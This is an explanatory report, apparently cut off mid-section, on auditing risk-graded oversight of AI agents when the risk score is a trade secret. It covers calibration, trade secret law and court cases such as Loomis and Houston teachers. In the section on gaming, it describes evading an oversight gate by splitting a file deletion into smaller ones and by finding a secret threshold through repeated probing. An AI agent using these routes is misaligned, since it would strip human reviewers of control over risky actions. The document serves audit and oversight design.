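# Auditing AI oversight decisions when the risk metric is a trade secret

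## What is graded oversight, and what would an audit of it check?

Graded oversight is supervision of an AI system that becomes stricter as the risk score of an action rises. The system, or a separate program, gives each action a number or label for how risky it is. Low-scoring actions run without review, while high-scoring ones wait for a person's approval or do not run at all. Developers use graded oversight for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. The company that owns the agent often owns the score too, and may treat its formula as a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. An outside auditor then has to judge the oversight without seeing the formula.

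Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to mitigate its risks. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that standard, the number of actions a person has looked at matters little in itself.

### Why not have a person approve everything?

AI agents take more actions than people can carefully review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the figure proves little on its own. The same page reports stronger evidence from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission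 prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the result while promoting an automated gate as the alternative, and the testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects. But that was equally true at the start of a session, so it does not easily explain why the refusal rate fell.

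*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that in 80 of them, users had let every action through without a prompt. It attributes this to the hundreds of prompts per session they would otherwise have had to answer. Adding more review can also reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as cases arrive, and safety in the model peaks at an escalation rate well below 100%. This result comes from a simulation on scored data, not a study of people, though it fits what happened to Anthropic's testers.

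Official and expert guidance has moved towards grading for the same reason. A May 2026 meeting in Singapore produced an international consensus on AI safety, and its companion report on agents accepts that nobody can approve each step of a long task. The report calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and allows developers to relax approval for agents that have proved reliable. Reversibility matters because a person can repair an overwritten scratch file but may be unable to recall a leaked password. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) similarly has a person take part in medium- and high-risk decisions and monitor low-risk ones from a distance.

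### From action to outcome

In a graded system, the agent proposes an action and the system scores it. The system then compares the score with one or more thresholds, which are scores at which the treatment changes. The cases between two thresholds form a tier, and the treatment for each tier is to run the action, check it again, ask a person, or block it. Each decision later has an outcome, either harmful or harmless. The audit record is the logged entry for one decision, and it contains the action, score, threshold, treatment and outcome.

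*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system Meta runs in production to review and approve some software changes without a human reviewer. A machine-learned Diff Risk Score ranks each change by how likely it is to cause trouble, mainly a failure in the live product. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it falls among the safest 5%. Changes from automated tasks with a strong safety record qualify if they fall among the safest 50%. Qualifying changes must still pass other checks, including a review by a language model, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The outcomes are whether engineers later reverse the change and whether it causes an incident.

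Meta's score is a percentile rank, so it shows how risky a change is relative to other changes, not how likely it is to cause an incident. A change in the safest half could have a one in a hundred chance of causing one, or one in a million. Adams and colleagues report that after Meta moved a threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%, and that the changes it reviewed had one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes. They add that this comparison is not a causal estimate. RADAR handles changes selected for being safe, so one would expect fewer incidents among them even if its review had no effect.

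OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a different first tier. Most of its actions run inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage they can do, and a separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped for the user. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewing agent can approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. An auditor would therefore need a record of how the agent judged the user's authorisation as well as the risk.

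The outcome is the hardest link to establish. Suppose the harm is that an agent did something its user had not authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the user, the operator who deploys the agent, the agent itself and the tool it calls. On its account, an action is authorised only if it falls within what the right person delegated, and a valid password does not show that it does. Participants in the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying inside the workspace they had permission to use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a strict rule that counts everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

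Reasonable people will label such cases differently. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Past approvals are a poor substitute for considered labels because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* warns, repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue. How accurate the score looks therefore depends partly on who decides what counts as unauthorised.

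### An invented gate

A hypothetical company uses a gate to score 100,000 agent actions a month on the chance that the user had not authorised them. Two thresholds divide the scores into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions per month | Average score | Treatment | Unauthorised actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95,000 | 0.1% | Run unreviewed | 95 |
| Middle | 4,500 | 4% | Second automated check | 180 |
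| High | 500 | 50% | A person decides | 250 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.525% | | 525 |

The argument for grading is that the person sees only one action in 200, but those actions include almost half of the unauthorised ones that the score predicts. The drawback, shown in the first row, is that 95 unauthorised actions run unchecked each month if the scores are right. The false-negative rate, the share of harmful cases that the system lets through, is then at least 18% (95 out of 525), because the second check and the person may miss more. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the system flags or blocks, is about 4.6% (4,570 of 99,475 harmless actions) if being sent for any further check counts as a flag.

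### Calibration, discrimination and honesty

A score is calibrated if about x per cent of the cases given a risk of x per cent turn out to be harmful. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) call this moderate calibration in *Calibration*, a paper on medical prediction. They distinguish it from mean calibration, which requires only that the average prediction match the overall rate. Mean calibration would be a bad standard for the invented gate. If 525 actions were unauthorised and all of them came from the low tier, the total would match the prediction exactly, but the person would have read only harmless requests that month.

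Discrimination, in the statistical sense, is how well a score separates harmful cases from harmless ones, whatever its scale. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If the invented scores are right and every action has its tier's average score, the gate's AUC is about 0.90.

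A model can discriminate well, meaning it ranks patients correctly by risk, and still be terribly calibrated. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a model that predicts a 7% risk for one patient and 1% for another when the observed risks are 70% and 10%. With a fixed threshold, such errors change who gets which treatment. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of heart disease risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, tested on two million British patients. The models separated patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

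The opposite error, scoring risk too low, is worse for an overseer. If every score in the invented gate were divided by ten, the order of the actions and the AUC would stay the same, but the top 500 actions would average 5%, close to the old average of the middle tier. If the thresholds didn't change, most of those actions would presumably skip the human reviewer.

Suppose a score gives every action a risk of 0.525%, and 525 of the 100,000 actions turn out to be unauthorised. The score is perfectly calibrated but useless for grading, because any threshold puts all the actions on the same side. If the company sent a person 500 actions chosen at random, it could expect that person to see two or three unauthorised ones instead of 250. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the same point with a rain forecast that never changes, which meets the calibration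 criterion but serves people's decisions less well than finer forecasts would.

What the flat score lacks is sharpness, a measure of how much the real risk varies between cases with different scores. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) relates it to calibration in a formula:

mean squared error = variance of outcomes − sharpness + lack of calibration

The left side is the score's error, the average squared gap between the score and what happened, counting an unauthorised action as 1 and any other as 0. The variance of outcomes depends only on how common unauthorised actions are, and is 0.00522 in the example. The flat score is perfectly calibrated but has no sharpness, so its error equals that variance. The three-tier score, if calibrated, has a sharpness of 0.00130, which reduces its error to 0.00393. Both scores would then pass a calibration test, even though the three-tier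 score has a quarter less error.

Testing calibration alone can even favour a flat score, which gives every case the same number. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that on every previously known calibration measure, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never makes the result worse, whatever the outcomes. In one example, the true risks are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports each risk exactly gets a calibration error of at least one third, because no two forecasts are alike and each is compared with a single yes-or-no outcome. A forecaster who always answers one half gets an error that shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. The paper introduces a measure on which reporting the true risks gives the lowest expected error, but a company audited with one of the older measures has a reason to average out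 differences between its scores.

Graded oversight is honest if the company uses the score and thresholds it states, on every case it claims to cover, and has not adjusted them to avoid scrutiny. A good score does not guarantee honesty. Suppose the invented company is short of reviewers and quietly raises its upper threshold, so that only 250 of the 500 high-scoring actions reach a person, but keeps reporting the old threshold. Calibration and discrimination stay the same because the scores have not changed. A company can also be honest while using a score that predicts risk very poorly, if it applies the score to every action as promised.

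Meta's system shows how much such settings can matter. Adams and colleagues disclose that one part of the company uses a threshold so relaxed that the risk score effectively no longer holds back changes written by bots, which leaves the decision to the language-model reviewer. Meta was open about this, but an outsider who had heard only that Meta scores every change would have wrongly assumed that the score could still hold those changes back.

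### Who wants to look, and what can they see?

The person affected by an action, such as a user whose files an agent deleted, wants the record of one decision and a way to contest it. The customer, a business that runs the agent on its own systems, wants to know whether the tiers suit its risks. A hired auditor examines the system as far as the contract allows. The regulator checks compliance with the law and may have powers to demand material. Members of the public see only what someone publishes, though they may bear some of the harm. One disclosure will not suit them all, because publishing a formula ends its secrecy, while showing it to a regulator in confidence could still keep it secret.

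*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can choose the inputs and see the outputs, but nothing else. An auditor who receives only a file of old scores therefore has less than black-box access. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the system's inner workings, such as a model's weights, and grey-box access gives a limited view of them. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding material such as documentation, training data, logs and internal test results. The paper also classes source code as outside-the-box, but the code that computes a risk score may simply be the formula written out, in which case reading it amounts to white-box access.

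*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks and relies on querying the system, plus limited non-public information. The next takes months and adds grey-box access, extensive internal documents and staff interviews. For graded oversight, logs and configuration files matter at least as much as the formula, because an auditor will find in them, and not in the formula, the thresholds in force on a given date and the list of actions that never went through the gate.

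An audit of the invented gate would check three things. The first is whether a score of 4% means a 4% risk, so that about 180 of the 4,500 middle-tier actions turn out to be unauthorised. The second is whether the company applied the score as stated to all 100,000 actions, and whether the top 500 reached a person. The third is whether anyone designed or changed the score, the thresholds or the definition of "unauthorised" to reduce scrutiny. A month of accurate scores and complete records may not settle the third question, because it concerns motive and history. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know an auditor's tests can adjust a system's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaws.

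## What does trade secret law protect, and from whom?

Trade secret law protects a company against people who take its confidential information or pass it on without permission. It gives the company no general right to refuse questions from a court or a regulator. Calling a risk score a trade secret therefore does little to determine what an auditor is allowed to see, and the rules may differ for the formula, the thresholds and the error rates.

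### The legal tests

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. It uses the definition in the US Code (2021), which covers business, technical and financial information of all kinds, including formulas, methods and codes. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, makes actual secrecy a separate element. A company cannot protect a formula that everyone in its field already knows, even if it guards its own copy carefully.

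The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets a similar test. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information neither generally know it nor have ready access to it. It must also have commercial value because it is secret, and its lawful holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, lists these conditions in a country summary. The directive gave the EU its first common definition of a trade secret. Before then, protection differed markedly between member states, according to Dubey's *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (2026).

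No office registers trade secrets or checks them in advance, so a trade secret is only the company's claim until someone contests it. The directive lets outsiders discover the same information independently, or observe and test a product that is on the market or lawfully in their possession. US law also permits reverse engineering. An auditor who sends thousands of test actions through a gate and works out how it behaves has not stolen the formula, though a contract may forbid such testing.

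The same tests explain why a company can show a formula to an auditor and still have a secret. Showing the formula to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement does not make it generally known, and the agreement is itself one of the reasonable steps. Companies often share secrets with employees and suppliers on these terms. Publishing the formula would end the protection, because rivals could then read it. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that a trade secret ceases to exist once the public knows it. Confidential disclosure still carries some risk, because a wide enough leak would also end the secret, even though the company could sue the auditor who leaked it.

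### What exactly is secret?

A risk score consists of several pieces of information, which differ in what an outsider could do with them, and a company may want to hide them all. The table uses the hypothetical gate from the previous section, which scores an agent's actions by how likely it is that the user did not authorise them.

| Item | In the invented gate | Use to a rival | Use to someone avoiding review |
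|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | How the gate turns inputs into a score | Copy the gate | Work out any action's score in advance |
| Features | Inputs, such as the number of files an action deletes | Save research on what to measure | Change whichever inputs are cheap to change |
| Weights | How much each input counts | Copy the gate, given the features | Choose the most effective input to change |
| Thresholds | Scores at which the second check and human review begin | Little | Stop just short of review, if the score is predictable |
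| Training data | Past actions with labels | Train a competing gate | Find kinds of action the gate has rarely met |
| Error rates | For example, a false-negative rate of 18% | Compare products | Little from an overall rate, more from a breakdown |

Hattingh observes that companies can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" information, because those details let a competitor replicate the product. On that reasoning, a company has a strong claim to secrecy for the formula, weights and training data, and a weak one for the overall error rates. A competitor couldn't build a gate just from knowing that the error rate is 18%. Hiding that figure is valuable mainly because customers who knew it might buy from someone else. A company could still argue that this kind of value counts, since the EU directive's recitals mention harm to the holder's business and financial interests. But it would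 then be using trade secret law to keep buyers from learning how well the product works, which has little to do with copying.

### Copying by rivals

Suppose the invented company spent a year labelling agent actions to train its gate. A rival that could download the result would avoid that work, and the company would have less reason to do such work again. This is a good argument against publishing the formula, weights or training data, but a much weaker one against publishing a general description or an error rate.

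Sending the formula to every user of a popular coding agent, with no duty of confidence, would effectively publish it, even though the people whose actions the gate scores are rarely competitors. Most users need only the inputs the gate used and the main reasons for one decision. In its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling on credit scores, the EU's top court left it to an authority or court to weigh a person's claim to such information against a company's secrets.

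The copying argument has little force against an auditor who is bound to confidentiality. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, warns that outside access can jeopardise trade secrets. It proposes vetting the researchers, and monitoring and limiting what they see. An auditor who also works for a competitor would be a real danger, but choosing a different auditor would address that.

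### Gaming by those scored

The other main argument for secrecy is that people who know how a score works can lower it without lowering the risk. If the gate counts the files an action deletes, a user or an agent can split one deletion of 1,000 files into 20 deletions of 50, and the same files are deleted without human review. The NTIA acknowledges a related danger, that outside access may expose the controls a company uses to prevent misuse.

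The strength of the gaming argument depends on the feature. If the gate gives a lower score to deletions with a backup, publishing that fact will lead people to make backups, which is what an overseer wants. But if people learn that splitting a deletion lowers its score, they can split it without making it safer. A company that relies on this argument should therefore be able to say which features could be gamed, at least to someone who will keep the list confidential.

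Secrecy is also a weak defence when people can keep trying. Suppose the gate blocks deletions above a secret limit, somewhere between 1 and 1,024 files. A user with a folder of worthless files can try deleting 512, then 256 or 768 depending on the result, and will find the limit in ten attempts. It would usually take longer in practice, because real scores combine many features and a company can watch for probing, but repeated use still gradually reveals the secret.

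The gaming argument can justify not telling the public the exact thresholds, the manipulable features or the details of what the gate misses. It applies most directly to the scored party, who would do the gaming but also has the best claim to an explanation. It barely applies to an auditor, who submits no actions for approval and gains nothing from a low score.

The company can game the score too, for instance by quietly moving a threshold. Hiding the thresholds from users may stop some evasion, but hiding them from the auditor as well would protect evasion by the company.

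### COMPAS and the limits of public records

US courts have faced these arguments when public bodies used private companies' scores to make decisions about people. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe that rates the risk of reoffending on scales of one to ten. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores should not determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited them, among other factors, in ruling out probation, and imposed two sentences totaling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

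In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a COMPAS score whose workings were secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges may consider COMPAS scores within certain limits, and noted that other factors independently supported his sentence. The vote was 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

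*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, explains why the court accepted the tool's secrecy. Loomis could see his scores and check the inputs taken from his record and his questionnaire, and earlier studies had found the tool reasonably accurate. But the court required future reports to warn judges that the method is proprietary, that the scores rest on group data, and that nobody had validated them on Wisconsin's population.

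The warning is accurate but gives a judge no way to correct for the problem. Loomis's expert, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. A judge who does not know the comparison group, or how often its members reoffend, cannot turn a score of eight out of ten into a probability.

Journalists got further with public records. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. ProPublica's data give this some support, since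 about 63% of the black defendants rated higher risk reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants.

Both sides could be right because the groups had different overall rates of recorded reoffending. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relation in 2017:

false-positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × s

In this formula, r is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders the tool flags. For black defendants in Broward, r, v and s are roughly 0.51, 0.63 and 0.72, which gives 44%. For white defendants, they are roughly 0.39, 0.59 and 0.52, which gives 23%. Since v is nearly equal for the two groups, much of the gap comes from r, and the rest mostly from s. The dispute was largely about which kind of equality matters, and access to the tool's formula would not have settled it.

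Outsiders could measure how often COMPAS was wrong, but they could not establish whether Northpointe's software had calculated a particular person's score correctly. Access would have helped with that. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to reconstruct COMPAS from the Broward records. They concluded that the scores depended on age in a way ProPublica's statistical model had missed, and need not depend on race beyond its links with age and criminal history. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores. These scores might have been the result of data-entry errors, or they might have been correct given questionnaire answers that the public records lacked.

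### Teacher scores in Houston

From 2011, Houston's school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a score from the software company SAS that compares the growth in their students' test results with the state average. The court's opinion in the teachers' lawsuit gives the thresholds between the five ratings, but SAS withheld the formula and source code from both the teachers and the district, which was its customer. The district admitted that it did not verify the scores or hire anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert saw more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. If the district found a mistake in a teacher's score, it would not promptly correct it.

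In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas defined accuracy in a way that suits an audit of graded oversight. A teacher's score is accurate if the vendor calculated it according to its own algorithm, with the right data and properly working software. A score can be accurate in this sense and still be badly calibrated as a measure of good teaching. The teachers could not check either the accuracy or the calibration of their scores.

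The court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes away something protected, in this case a job. The district said it had dismissed nobody on EVAAS alone, but in letters to some teachers it cited low scores as the ground for dismissal. The case differs in an important way from Loomis, where the judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

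SAS kept its trade secret. According to a line of the opinion quoted in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017), the proper remedy was to "overturn the policy" of making such decisions with secret algorithms. The parties settled later that year, before trial. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national body, said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards. If a vendor is entitled to its secret, a public body that needs to justify its decisions may have to stop using the score.

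### Reading the code in confidence

Courts can also order a company to show its code to one side in a case under a protective order, which restricts who may see the code and what they may do with it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), prosecutors were relying on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. The defence wanted to examine the program's source code, and a New Jersey appeals court ordered this kind of access.

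A California appeals court had refused a similar request in 2015, in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*. According to Cen and colleagues, it reasoned that patents and articles already described the method and that published studies had validated it. The New Jersey court looked at who had written those studies. TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, was an author of six of the seven, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement, so using them as a reason to refuse an independent check would have been circular.

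The New Jersey court also had an example of what a code review can find. New York City's medical examiner had developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program built on the same general method. Reviewers who read its source code found that the program left out some DNA locations that carried little information. Neither the description of the method nor the documentation mentioned this step, which was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt, according to Cen and colleagues.

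The finding matters for a secret risk score because a company could give an auditor an honest description of its formula while its software discards some inputs before applying it. The description would be accurate but incomplete, and the scores would be wrong. The New Jersey order shows that a court can allow a check for such errors without making the code public.

### How companies keep evidence out of court

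Many disputes over automated systems end before a judge considers the merits. Cen and colleagues attribute this partly to a Catch-22 in which claimants must show why hidden evidence matters before they can get it, but often can't show that without seeing it. Companies argue that the claimant doesn't need the material, or that producing it would cost too much, expose secrets or invade users' privacy.

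One argument against the need for disclosure is that the software only assists a human decision-maker. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, immigration authorities said their Chinook software displayed applicants' information to officers. The court accepted this description and did not order access to the officers' working notes or a risk indicator. No one could obtain Chinook's spreadsheets, because the authorities deleted them daily. The insurer UnitedHealth similarly called its nH Predict tool a guide for physicians. But its policies promised that physicians would make care decisions, so patients could sue for breach of contract on the ground that the tool was actually making them.

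An auditor should not accept the same argument from a company with graded oversight, even though a person decides every high-scoring case. In the invented gate, the score alone determines that 95,000 actions a month never reach a person. The Canadian case also shows that a missing record can block an inquiry as completely as a secret one.

The argument from cost comes up in *The New York Times v. Microsoft*, a copyright case about the training of AI models. OpenAI, also a defendant, gave the newspapers two virtual machines to search its training data. The Times had spent over 150 hours gathering evidence when the search results on one machine disappeared. The newspaper blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers' side had used the machine. The newspapers had access to the data, but they had to do most of the work and had little control over the equipment.

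Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for courts. First, the claimant must be unable to prove the case with what it has, but able to prove it with the company's level of access. Second, the court compares two ratios:

benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access / risk of minimum access

The minimum access is the least that would let the claimant reproduce the basis of the claim. The benefit is what the claimant would otherwise have to spend to get equivalent access. The risk is the company's possible loss, weighted by its likelihood. If a formula is worth $10 million as a secret, publishing it carries a risk of $10 million. If a supervised inspection has a 1% chance of causing a leak that destroys the secret, its risk is $100,000. The company may offer a substitute, such as test results or supervised access, as long as it would prove the same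 point with no worse a ratio of benefit to risk. The company may also let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion instead of opening its files.

The ratios are less exact than they look. Each side has a stake in the estimates, and a system can be expensive to rebuild even if access to it would prove little. The idea of substitution is more useful. For example, an auditor who wants to show that a company moved a threshold may not need the formula.

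### When is compelled disclosure a taking?

A US company may also object that a disclosure law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had submitted health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency, as the law required for selling its pesticides. Whether disclosing such data was a taking depended on the confidentiality rules in force when the company submitted them. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could be a taking. Disclosure was not a taking for data submitted before 1972, when the statute had no such guarantee, or after 1978, when companies knew the new disclosure rules and chose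 to apply anyway.

To decide whether a rule takes a company's property, courts now weigh the company's reasonable expectations, its economic loss and the rule's public purpose. A rule announced in advance as a condition of selling a product is therefore more likely to be upheld than one that applies to secrets the company already developed under a promise of confidentiality. Takings doctrine restrains only governments, so a customer can require access to the formula as a condition of buying a gate without committing a taking.

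The current test case is a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would destroy its trade secrets, violate the First Amendment by compelling speech, and leave it unsure what to disclose. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers models released since 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that covering models released before the law took effect could strengthen a takings claim. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing.

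In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that xAI described what AI companies in general might keep secret, but did not allege that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. He also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but that was not enough to block the law (order quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

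The company, now called SpaceXAI, appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The duty to disclose remains in force, and the trial court has paused its own proceedings. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law for now, so even a ruling for the company would not finally decide whether AB 2013 takes its property.

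A law that required companies to publish a risk formula would face a stronger legal challenge than AB 2013, because a formula is specific enough for a rival to copy. Giving the formula to a regulator or auditor in confidence would reduce its value far less. California's SB 53, a safety law for the most advanced AI models, avoids much of the problem by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj points out that redaction reduces the risk of a takings claim but may also undercut transparency. For a risk score, much would depend on whether an outsider could read the unredacted version and judge whether the deleted passages were really trade secrets.

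## What can an auditor test with only scores and outcomes?

An auditor can test calibration without seeing the formula, because calibration depends only on scores and outcomes. Suppose the company provides a file that lists, for each action, the score it received before it ran and whether the user had authorised it. The auditor groups the actions by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its actions that were unauthorised. The test is the same whether a three-line rule or a large neural network produced the scores.

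An auditor can compare scores with actual rates of harm only if the scores correspond to probabilities. With a percentile rank like Meta's, an auditor could check only whether changes with riskier ranks cause more incidents. For such ranks, or for labels such as "low" and "high", the auditor can ask the company to write down the rate of harm it expects in each tier before anyone looks at the outcomes. The file must also contain the original scores, because if the company recalculates them later, it may use a newer model trained on those outcomes.

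### Comparing scores with outcomes

The hypothetical gate predicted 525 unauthorised actions among 100,000. Suppose a full check finds 665. A reliability table compares the predictions with the findings in each tier.

| Tier | Actions | Average score | Predicted | Found | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 285 | 0.3% |
| Middle | 4,500 | 4% | 180 | 180 | 4% |
| High | 500 | 50% | 250 | 200 | 40% |

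The middle tier is right, the high tier is less dangerous than its scores suggest, and the low tier has three times as many unauthorised actions as the company claimed. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the table into one number:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |oₖ − pₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of actions in tier k, N is the total, oₖ is the observed rate and pₖ is the average score. The gate's ECE is 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.045 × 0 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0024, or 0.24 percentage points. This low figure is little reassurance, because unauthorised actions are so rare that even a gate that scored every action at zero would have an ECE of only 0.67 points.

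The Brier score is the usual name for the mean squared error described earlier, when the outcome is yes or no:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

In this formula, pᵢ is the score of action i, and yᵢ is 1 if the action was unauthorised and 0 if not. If every action in a tier has the tier's average score p, a tier with n actions, h of them unauthorised, contributes h(1 − p)² + (n − h)p² to the sum. The three tiers contribute 284.5, 172.8 and 125.0, which gives a Brier score of 0.00582. If the share of unauthorised actions in each tier had matched its average score, the Brier score would have been 0.00393.

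Most of that increase comes from additional unauthorised actions in the low tier, where the gate gives them the same score as harmless ones. Very little comes from miscalibration itself. If the company corrected its three scores to 0.3%, 4% and 40%, the Brier score would fall only to 0.00577, and over 90% of the improvement would come from the high tier. An auditor of graded oversight should therefore read the reliability table row by row, starting with the low tier, where the error amounts to 190 extra unauthorised actions a month that nobody reviews.

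Chance also produces gaps. The typical random error in an observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 2.2 percentage points for 500 actions at 50%, so a gap of 10 points in the high tier is unlikely to be luck. But if the auditor split those 500 actions into 50 groups of ten, the average gap would be about 12 points even if every score were accurate. Fixing the groups in advance prevents either side from choosing a split that helps its case. The company's own tiers are a natural choice, though a large tier may need dividing because its average can be accurate even when it contains a dangerous group of actions.

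### The outcomes nobody records

The table requires a label for every action. In practice, graded oversight produces labels mainly for the cases it reviews, and the 95,000 low-scoring actions have none. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An auditor can learn from such records how often the gate stops harmless actions, but not how often it lets harmful ones through.

Complaints are a poor substitute for missing outcome data because the harder a kind of harm is to notice, the less often users will report it and the better the gate will look. If users notice and report one in ten unauthorised actions, the 285 in the low tier will lead to about 28 reports. The company could compare those 28 with the 95 it predicted and conclude that its gate was too cautious, even though the true number was three times the prediction.

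Some harm may never appear in the company's records. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes failures that emerge when agents from different organisations interact, and that no single organisation's controls cover. An auditor using only one company's log could miss these failures even after labelling every entry.

The treatment can also change the outcome. When a reviewer blocks a dangerous deletion, no files disappear, so a log of damage would make a correct high score look like a false alarm. Defining the outcome as "unauthorised" instead of "damaging" helps, because a reviewer can judge whether the user authorised an action even if it never ran.

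### How many low-scoring cases are enough?

To find the missing errors, the auditor can draw a random sample of low-scoring actions and ask people to label them. The auditor should draw the sample from the complete list of these actions, and only after the company can no longer change the log. Otherwise the company could leave out awkward cases or prepare the ones it expects the auditor to see.

Suppose the sample contains n actions and none is unauthorised. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

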